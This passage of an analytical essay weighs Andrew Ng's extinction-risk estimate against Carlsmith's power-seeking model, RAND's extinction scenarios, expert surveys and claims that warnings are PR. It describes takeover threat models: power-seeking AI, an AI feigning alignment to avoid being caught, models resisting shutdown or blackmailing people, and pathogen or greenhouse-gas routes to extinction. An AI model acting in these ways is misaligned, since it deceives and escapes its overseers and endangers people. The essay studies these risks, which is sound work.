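Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument could just as easily overstate an ordinary risk as understate it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, there is hardly any room for the truth to be lower. A better objection to the formula is that its 1% chance of extinction in the case where Ng is wrong needs justification. He could have reasoned badly and still be right that the danger is tiny. If the chance of extinction in that case were one in a million, the possibility of error would add only one in 100 million, and his figure would barely change. The formula therefore can't settle how dangerous AI is, but it does show that a short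 argument can't by itself establish odds as long as one in 10 million, because a reader would first have to be almost certain that the argument was right.

Ord and colleagues suggest becoming more certain by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, since the two are less likely to both fail than either is to fail alone. For Ng, the second argument could be the physical difficulty of killing everybody.

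### The same method with a different answer

Joseph Carlsmith used Ng's method two years before Ng did, and got about 5%. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, breaks the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or strategy, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would help it (65%).
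- There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
- It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of them do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

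The product is 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The original figure is more useful for comparison with Ng's because it comes with a full set of inputs.

| | Ng | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 100 years | Up to 2070 |
| A dangerous system appears and goes wrong | Under 0.1% | 13.5% (65% × 80% × 40% × 65%) |
| Nobody stops it before the worst outcome | Under 0.01% (1% × 1%) | 38% (40% × 95%) |
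| Worst outcome | Every human dies | Humanity permanently loses power |
| Total | Under 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 20 |

Carlsmith's total is roughly 500,000 times Ng's. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 135 on whether a dangerous system will appear and go wrong, and by a factor of about 3,800 on whether anyone could then stop it and how much harm it could do. The second gap is much larger, although people usually describe the dispute as being about whether AI will turn against its makers.

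Some of the 3,800 arises because Carlsmith counts a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, while Ng counts only extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that insiders' estimates of "doom" are ambiguous in the same way. To compare the same outcome, one could multiply Carlsmith's 5% by Ng's own 1% for gaining the means to kill everyone. That gives about one in 2,000, still some 5,000 times Ng's result.

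The rest of the gap is mostly about how reliably people would correct AI failures. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will probably cause smaller disasters first, and that recalls, new laws or even international bans could follow and might well be enough. His 40% means that people would more likely than not regain control even after $1 trillion of damage. Ng's figures imply that they would prevent the worst at least 99.99% of the time. Carlsmith is less confident because AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from the early failures, especially if AI is doing the research. Careful developers might also lose business to careless ones. And a system with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release, because misbehaving early would get it caught.

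This last possibility also bears on Ng's argument that AI systems already know what people want, because an AI that was only pretending to share its makers' aims would need to know them too. Later evidence about how models behave in tests matters more here than any argument Ng or Carlsmith could have made beforehand.

Carlsmith admits that his estimate is also shaky. When he tried low and high values for the six claims, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also worried that his scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with already found it alarming. His 5% is therefore a rough judgment. But even 1% would be 100,000 times Ng's figure, and Carlsmith's inputs take more account of how each step, if it happened, would change the probability of the next.

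### Who has to prove what

Ng would probably object that his opponents are asking him to do the impossible. In the Senate statement he again complained that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen", and again compared them to the argument that radio waves could draw aliens to Earth.

This objection has some merit, as the formula from Ord and colleagues helps to show. Nobody can be completely certain that radio broadcasts are safe, because any argument that they are might contain a mistake. If the small remaining chance of disaster were enough to justify precautions, people would have to guard against every danger anyone could imagine. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", because somebody could extract almost any sacrifice from a person by threatening a large enough catastrophe.

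*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes up this objection. It defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before taking a warning seriously, citing the engineers who warned NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had only their judgement, not large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide, since ignoring them was also a decision. On the mugging problem, the paper argues that the probabilities researchers claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This won't persuade Ng, who thinks that even experts overestimate rare disasters. A more useful difference between AI and the aliens is that people have described how an AI disaster would happen in enough detail for a sceptic to say which step he rejects and why, as Ng did for the senators.

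Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, took a different view of the burden of proof before the same forum. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he argued that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as the makers of medicines and aircraft do. Bengio also compared AI to medicines, and wanted a potentially dangerous AI to be treated as unsafe until its developer proved it safe.

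Ng is partly addressing a different question from Russell and Bengio. He is right that anyone who asserts that AI will probably kill everyone needs to give an argument, and that "you can't prove it won't" isn't one. Russell and Bengio want the people creating a possible danger to show that the risk is acceptable. A drug company asked to show that its drug is acceptably safe can't just answer that it is impossible to prove a negative.

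But Ng could answer that extinction risk can't be tested the way drugs are. A company can give a drug to a few thousand volunteers and count the side effects, but no trial could show that a future AI has less than a one in a million chance of ending humanity, so a strict enough rule would amount to a ban. Russell concedes that "safe" is too vague to be a legal requirement as it stands. He suggests starting with proof that a system won't do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers, though he says that passing such tests wouldn't make it harmless. Developers might eventually be able to meet that requirement, and it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the odds of extinction.

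Even if Ng's odds were right, they would not be a reason to ignore the subject. Ord and colleagues put the chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion per year, or one in 10 million per century. Governments spend large sums studying that risk because an impact could kill more than a billion people. Ng himself asked Congress for more money so that technical agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology could draw up realistic AI disaster scenarios and estimate the odds of each.

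### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, produced the sort of scenarios Ng had asked for. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started out as sceptics, hypothesising that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone and ignored whether it would want to.

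Vermeer's team thought that humanity would most likely survive a nuclear war, the example Ng used, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, since some people could move towards the poles.

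Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had cut themselves off. The team also found that the whole planet could be made uninhabitable with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons would be enough, less than the weight of plastic made each year, but an AI would have to get the gases made without international monitors stopping it.

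Vermeer concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause extinction, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after people were gone. Ng left the last one out of his calculation. An AI that killed the people who run power stations and make computer chips would soon stop working, unless it already had machines to replace them. If Ng had added a step for this, his estimate would have been even smaller.

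The RAND work therefore supports Ng's view that killing everyone is much harder than films suggest. It weakens his claim, in the Senate statement, that he could see no plausible path to extinction, because a sceptical team looked for one and found two that it couldn't rule out. Vermeer gave no probability for either and doubted that such figures help policymakers, so the article neither confirms nor refutes Ng's 1%. Vermeer thought developers might plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He also opposed shutting down AI development, because people value the benefits too much to give them up for such an uncertain danger.

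Members of the Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. They thought RAND had overstated the difficulty of the task, because an AI that had already taken control wouldn't need to hide or hurry. Past genocides show how easily a government can kill a population it rules, even with simple technology. This reply deals well with the problems of isolated survivors and power stations, since the AI would have time to find the survivors and to build replacements for human workers before killing them. But it assumes the AI has already won control, which Ng thinks people and other AI systems would almost certainly prevent. His estimate also has a 100-year limit, so it wouldn't count an extinction in which people lost control of AI in 2040 and the last of them died in 2200.

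## How far do other experts agree with him?

In autumn 2026 many prominent people agreed with Ng that AI was not about to kill everyone, but they had different reasons, and some wanted much stricter rules than he does. In the best-known surveys, the typical AI researcher gives about a 5% chance of extinction or something nearly as bad. That is far below the most alarming estimates, but it is 500,000 times Ng's estimate of one in 10 million.

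### Sceptics who want more regulation

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, is close to Ng on the question of extinction in the next few years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers on 10 September that they need not worry about that scenario. He argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over and nobody managed to unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would kill everyone, and he had never seen the people issuing warnings do that well. He also thought they knew little about how wars work, which matters if they are predicting a war between humans and machines.

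This is a fair challenge to Coxon, who had not described a route to extinction. The RAND team looked for one and found that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible, which falls between Coxon's warning and Ng's estimate.

Marcus also makes a weaker claim than Ng. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, and says only that machines aren't trying to take over now and won't be soon. He accepts Coxon's account of what people inside the labs believe, whereas Ng took it for PR. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus predicted on television in October that AI would lead to deaths, and said that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough.

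In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at 10%. Ball wants urgent laws against harms that already exist, such as fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and deepfakes that undermine elections. He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the Hugging Face attack. She pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left its model a route to the internet, and that staff could have stopped it at any time if they had been paying attention.

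Mitchell rightly blames OpenAI. Her explanation is less reassuring about the future, because people who worry about losing control of AI expect companies to keep making such mistakes with more capable systems.

Vermeer, who led the RAND work, has a similar complaint to Ball's. He says in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts, because each relies on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. If he and Ball are right, the same objection applies to Ng's number, because Ng also had to assume how a rogue AI would behave and who would stop it, and he can't test those assumptions any more than Hubinger can test his.

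### Business leaders against a slowdown

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sounds more like Ng than any of these critics. Early in 2026 he complained that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with an end-of-the-world, "science fiction narrative", according to Deccan Herald's *AI adoption*. In September he rejected a broad slowdown, saying safety is "an engineering problem, not a legal one". He thought companies could move quickly and pause whenever a particular system wasn't safe, according to Asianet Newsable.

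Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gave a different reason. He thought competition and legal liability already gave AI companies enough incentive to build safe systems. This is plausible for harms after which customers can switch to a competitor and victims can sue. It is much less plausible for extinction, because no court could award damages afterwards, and a company that could lose its whole business in an ordinary disaster has nothing more to lose in a larger one. The investor Steve Eisman, known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, called the warnings "nonsense", mostly because he thought the companies stood to gain from them.

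Alexander Wang, Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, sounded more worried. In November he warned that people might lose control of AI that improved itself without constraint, and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams. Wang believed a good outcome was possible if the whole industry changed course. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down.

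### People who warn

Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that Hubinger's 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His main reason is still the danger of harmful subgoals.

Christiano's warning is more surprising because, as Semafor notes, he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of it "in the very near term". His change of mind gives other people more new information than a pessimist repeating himself would, but it doesn't show that his new view is the correct one.

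Russell argues that people who give a very capable system an objective will get exactly what they asked for, which may not be what they wanted, because nobody can list in advance everything a machine should leave alone. His argument doesn't depend on a probability estimate. Bengio fears that competition will push organisations into handing their decisions to AI. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit working on large-scale risks from AI, makes a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He notes that people already delegate decisions about whom to kill in war, and thinks society will give AI more power as it automates more of the economy.

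Individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) adds an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Even LeCun's upper limit is 1,000 times Ng's figure, though LeCun's actual estimate may be much lower.

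These people are estimating different things, so they can't simply be ranked by pessimism. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", though billions of people could survive either outcome.

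### A position in between

Ng has cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in support of his low estimate, but they don't share his outlook. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation, STABL, and explained why they disagree with both sides. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

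Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An AI might design new drugs very fast, but somebody would still have to test them on patients, which takes years. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease within a few years tend to overlook the trials. Others point to the trials but don't ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe. Kapoor and colleagues accuse many AI executives of the first mistake, and think some of the industry's harshest critics also assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

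They give no probability of extinction, but their view suggests that people would usually have time to notice trouble and respond. Ng's calculation and Carlsmith's differed most on this point. The weakness is that many of the obstacles they describe only slow down those who obey the rules. An AI trying to spread a disease wouldn't wait for a clinical trial, though it would still need laboratories, materials and people to help it.

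Kapoor and colleagues also expect powerful models to be widely available whatever the leading companies do. They therefore want societies to become more resilient to attacks and accidents, and they treat alignment as only one of several defences. Their view partly supports Ng on open models, but they want governments to prepare for serious failures that he tends to leave to engineers.

### What AI researchers told the pollsters

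Others compared the danger to science fiction before Ng did. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to find out how opinion was divided. They did so partly because some people were worried about superintelligence while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

The research group AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It does not appear to have published the 2024 results, so the 2023 survey is the latest with results available. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team contacted about 20,000 people for that survey, all of whom had published at six leading AI venues, and that 2,778 replied. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk.

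The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

| Version | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

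The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the first version ran from 0% to 70%. So the 5% is a midpoint between people who disagree.

The second row is also a reason for caution. People asked about AI causing a catastrophe through loss of control gave a median twice as high as people asked about AI causing one in any way, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. Naming a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Nolan reports the same 5% and 10% from the 2022 survey, so the difference doesn't seem to come from who happened to see which question.

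Grace also acknowledges that the question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. She suspects that many respondents had outcomes other than extinction in mind, and some said so in their comments. The figures therefore reflect researchers' views on existential risk, and a typical estimate for extinction alone would be lower by an unknown amount.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the published median would be too high. Grace guesses from a tiny informal poll that at most about 10% of those who didn't respond stayed away because of their opinions. At 10%, they would make up about 8.5% of everyone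 invited. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who replied, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. Grace says that answer is still 5%.

The result doesn't seem to be due to enthusiasts for the subject either, since the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher median, between 40% and 60%, when an audience of enthusiasts was asked a similar question before a discussion at Harvard.

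In the survey that best supports Ng, a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in 2025 to say in their own words what worried them. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports "a very different story" from the headlines about doom. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), respondents mentioned misinformation, lost jobs and surveillance, and about 3% raised existential risk.

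These results can both be right. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe some day and still name misinformation when asked what worries her, just as most people who insure their houses don't spend much time worrying about fire. The London survey is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry, but it doesn't show that they think the chance is negligible. AI Impacts also points out that only 4% of the people invited to the London survey responded, compared with 15% for its own.

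A newer study, from late 2025, asked 272 international experts about 24 risks from AI over three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. With practical precautions in place, the number fell to five, which included cyberattacks and weapons but also unemployment and inequality. "Catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these are not estimates of extinction risk. But the experts thought several everyday harms could become catastrophic, which is hard to square with the idea that worrying about catastrophe means neglecting everyday harms. Ng would probably welcome their view that precautions would help a good deal.

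### Forecasters against specialists

Experts in AI aren't necessarily good forecasters. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction, and 80 specialists in AI and other dangers. Both groups estimated various risks and tried to persuade each other, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments.

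The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the specialists' was 3%, according to Longterm Wiki. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap, so ignorance of each other's arguments can't fully explain it.

This is probably the best expert evidence on Ng's side, because skilled forecasters thought the specialists were too alarmed. But even 0.38% is 38,000 times his estimate, and it covers a shorter period.

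The institute later checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Everyone had underestimated progress in AI, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that the superforecasters had underestimated it most. According to Longterm Wiki, they had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that came about, while the specialists had given 24.6%. One of those advances was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%.

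That is a reason to trust their 0.38% somewhat less, since someone who expects AI to stay weak will naturally expect it to stay harmless. But it doesn't show that the specialists' 3% was right, because predicting AI's abilities is a different task from predicting whether it will kill people, and nobody has a track record at the second.

### Is an average of guesses worth anything?

Ng objects that averaging people's opinions doesn't measure anything. He also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work as a reason to think their estimates are too high. Kahneman found that people give too much weight to rare events they can picture vividly, and a war with machines is easy to picture because films have shown it for decades.

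One experiment supports Ng's doubts about the numbers more strongly than anything in the AI Impacts survey. Researchers showed a group of people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to estimate the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the usual way, a difference about as large as the one between Ng and the typical AI researcher.

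Grace replies that she knows of only one such result. She doubts that many researchers wrote 5% when they meant one in a million, since they could have written 0% or 1%. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures, though we would expect lower ones if more thought exposed the mistake. These points are reasonable, but they don't make 5% reliable. The experiment doesn't show that the low answers were better either, because people who have just read about lightning may be copying the scale of the examples.

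Kahneman's work also describes the opposite mistake. People who learn about a risk from experience rather than from a description often give a rare event too little weight because it has never happened to them. Before 2007, few bankers had lived through a severe financial crisis, and many behaved as though there couldn't be one. Nobody has experienced human extinction either, and Ng has worked on AI for decades without seeing it cause a disaster on anything like that scale, which can make a person too confident. Since psychology can explain errors in either direction, it can't show which side is wrong.

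Agreement can also mislead when people are repeating each other. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. This doesn't amount to 241 more independent opinions in Hinton's favor, because the models had probably absorbed published estimates in training, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Human researchers read the same books and posts, so a thousand of their answers may contain far fewer than a thousand independent judgments.

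The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further than Ng. She thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, but that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Ball also objects to the assumption that the people making a technology must know best, and argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate. Building a language model teaches people about language models, but much less about pandemics, war or how governments behave in an emergency, all of which affect whether anyone would survive.

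Grace's modest defence of her surveys is that they disprove a claim people used to make, that nobody who works on AI worries about it destroying humanity. If true, that would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, which is consistent with such worry, although the letter was about pace and not extinction. Grace also argues that governments have to guess how dangerous AI is whether they regulate it or leave it alone, and she would rather they relied on many informed guesses than on one that nobody admits to making.

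None of this shows that the worried researchers are correct, since averaging a field's answers won't remove an error its members all share. But Ng's own estimate is so low that he would have to be almost certain they are wrong. If he saw even a 1% chance that the superforecasters' 0.38% was about right, and no danger otherwise, he would have to put the risk at about one in 26,000, which is 380 times his figure.

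## Are the warnings a commercial tactic?

If Ng is right about the risk, many well-informed people are badly wrong, and he needs to explain why. The explanation he gives most often is money. In New Delhi, according to NDTV Profit, he called talk of AI ending the world "great PR" and "an effective tactic to convince investors", as well as a way to get governments to block free models.

In his 2023 Senate statement, Ng also blamed non-profits, which he said "create phantoms so that they can raise funds to fight the phantoms they conjured". Both there and in his newsletter that October, he accused some individuals of profiting from alarm but granted that others were sincere. This makes the charge hard to refute, because he can count any honest person as an exception.

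Each commercial motive for the warnings should leave evidence. A company that wants publicity should seek attention that makes its product look good. If it wants investors, the warnings should help it raise money, or it should at least expect them to. If it wants protection from rivals, it should be asking legislators for rules that it can afford to follow and they can't.

### Who organised the September publicity

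Constantin, writing on the day of Ng's Bloomberg interview, notes that The Next Web's own reporting had found people imitating Coxon's successful post rather than coordinating. Within days, tech workers were using its format for jokes.

A week later, Pirate Wires, a news site that covers Silicon Valley, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon on media appearances. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says the evidence came from two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after his post. Also on 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he answered, "Not at all."

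Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. RedState's hostile *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) acknowledges that the email dates from the day after, so his statement to the Post may have been true. His answer to Baier is harder to defend if Pirate Wires is right, because Baier did not ask only about the period before the post.

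Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* reports that Coxon wrote the thread in advance, revised it several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it, hoping it would go "a bit viral". David Sacks, an investor who ran AI policy in the Trump White House until March 2026, suspected a larger effort. He said an acquaintance had seen the Wall Street Journal's article on the resignation 18 minutes before Coxon posted. L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* points out that nobody can check this now because the newspaper has updated the page. Even if it is true, it would not be unusual, because people often brief a reporter before announcing news.

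Ng was therefore closer to the truth about PR than the first reporting suggested. But the firm's known connections are to people who want to stop the AI companies. It represents Yudkowsky and works with MIRI, the non-profit that Bourgon runs. Anthropic is unlikely to be the client, since the campaign accuses it of gambling with people's lives. Pirate Wires' findings fit Ng's 2023 charge against non-profits much better than his charge against the industry.

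Sacks and his supporters answer that the same money funds both. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter by amuse on X, traces grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic vehicle associated with the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. In 2025 the fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, and people from both groups shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. Tallinn also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The newsletter acknowledges that no document shows him directing anyone to post. His two interests also conflict, since the kind of slowdown these groups want would cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal unless it hurt the company's rivals more.

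Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with no sympathy for the campaign, offers a simpler explanation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He describes an organised ideological group with practised media tactics, which Coxon belonged to before he worked at a lab. He also writes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Political movements of every kind combine sincere belief with professional publicity, and that combination probably best describes what happened in September.

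### Did alarm help the companies raise money?

The claim about investors looks most plausible for Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to sell shares. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the companies' alarm could be marketing ahead of their stock market debuts.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, four days after Ng spoke in New Delhi. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports, and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to keep themselves running. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares the 93 pages of risks with 38 in the filing of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026)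 puts Anthropic's risk section at about 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people consider an existential threat, runs to 50,400 words.

A risk section is weak evidence of either hype or sincerity, because shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger that a company knew about and left out, so lawyers include everything they can think of. The founders' letter to prospective shareholders is more revealing. It describes Anthropic as founded in large part to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers", and Mint observes that the company presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. This makes the danger a reason to invest in the careful company. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, notes that critics have long suspected AI executives of casting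 themselves as the best stewards of a frightening technology.

Ng could strengthen this argument. Talk of extinction might deter investors less than talk of an ordinary defect. A warning that a car's brakes may fail puts off both buyers and investors. But an investor who takes seriously a warning that a product might kill everyone can't protect his money by buying other shares. He may as well price the stock as if humanity will survive, in which case he learns from the warning only that the product is very powerful.

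The warnings can also hurt a company, because frightened politicians can restrict it long before anything goes wrong. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Hubinger's post also came at an awkward time, because American securities rules require companies to be careful about what they say before a share sale. L'ADN notes that he endorsed Coxon's warning less than two hours after it appeared. A company is unlikely to promote itself by having a senior employee say that it has no plan for controlling its future product.

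OpenAI's behaviour is also hard to explain as salesmanship. Altman told Fortune in September that listing the company in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of concerns about AI safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) estimates the postponed sale at $60 billion or more, but says OpenAI may have been planning the delay anyway. Business Standard's editorial *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) dismissed AI executives' new talk of restraint as little more than "performative virtue signalling", and noted that they spoke up only after their own researchers had started a worldwide argument.

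Anthropic's share price doesn't settle whether the warnings are a commercial tactic. In September, estimates of the company's value ran to about $2 trillion. The offering in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, and it ended its first day of trading about 13% lower, at $1.3 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The offering still raised $81 billion, the most ever in a first share sale. But investors had other things to consider, including $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year and a net loss several times as large, and nobody can rerun the sale without the warnings to see what difference they made.

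### People who gave something up

The commercial explanation is weakest for people who lost money by speaking. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which could be worth a lot of money after a listing. At Stanford on 9 November he called the stake "blood money" but said he was keeping it because "I like money, bro." After several days of ridicule, he promised to give the full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name. His first answer was self-interested, but it doesn't suggest that he was warning people for profit, since he had spent two months urging governments to slow OpenAI down. The pledge does give Ng's supporters an argument, because the money would go to the field that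 Ng accused of living off imaginary dangers, and Coxon now hopes to work for a non-profit himself.

Other departures are also evidence against a commercial motive. Joe Benton, who backed Coxon's account, had left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, a non-profit research organisation, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Hinton gave up a job at Google in 2023. Bengio and Russell built their careers in universities, and anyone with their skills could earn far more by joining a lab than by criticising one. Their warnings bring them attention, as Ng said in 2023, but both were already among the most famous people in their field. Extra fame seems a small reward for telling the public that their life's work might be a terrible mistake.

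The people still at Anthropic are a harder case, because they hold shares and would profit from anything that raised the price. Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half the staff take part in a scheme that matches their share donations. Such pledges weaken the financial motive, but not the wish to win or to be in charge of an important technology, which can bias judgment as much as money can.

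Marks, who still works at Anthropic, agrees with Ng that commercial incentives matter, but he thinks they lead developers to keep building AI rather than to warn about it. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* reports his view that developers fear what they are building but continue because of those incentives and because a less responsible company might build it first.

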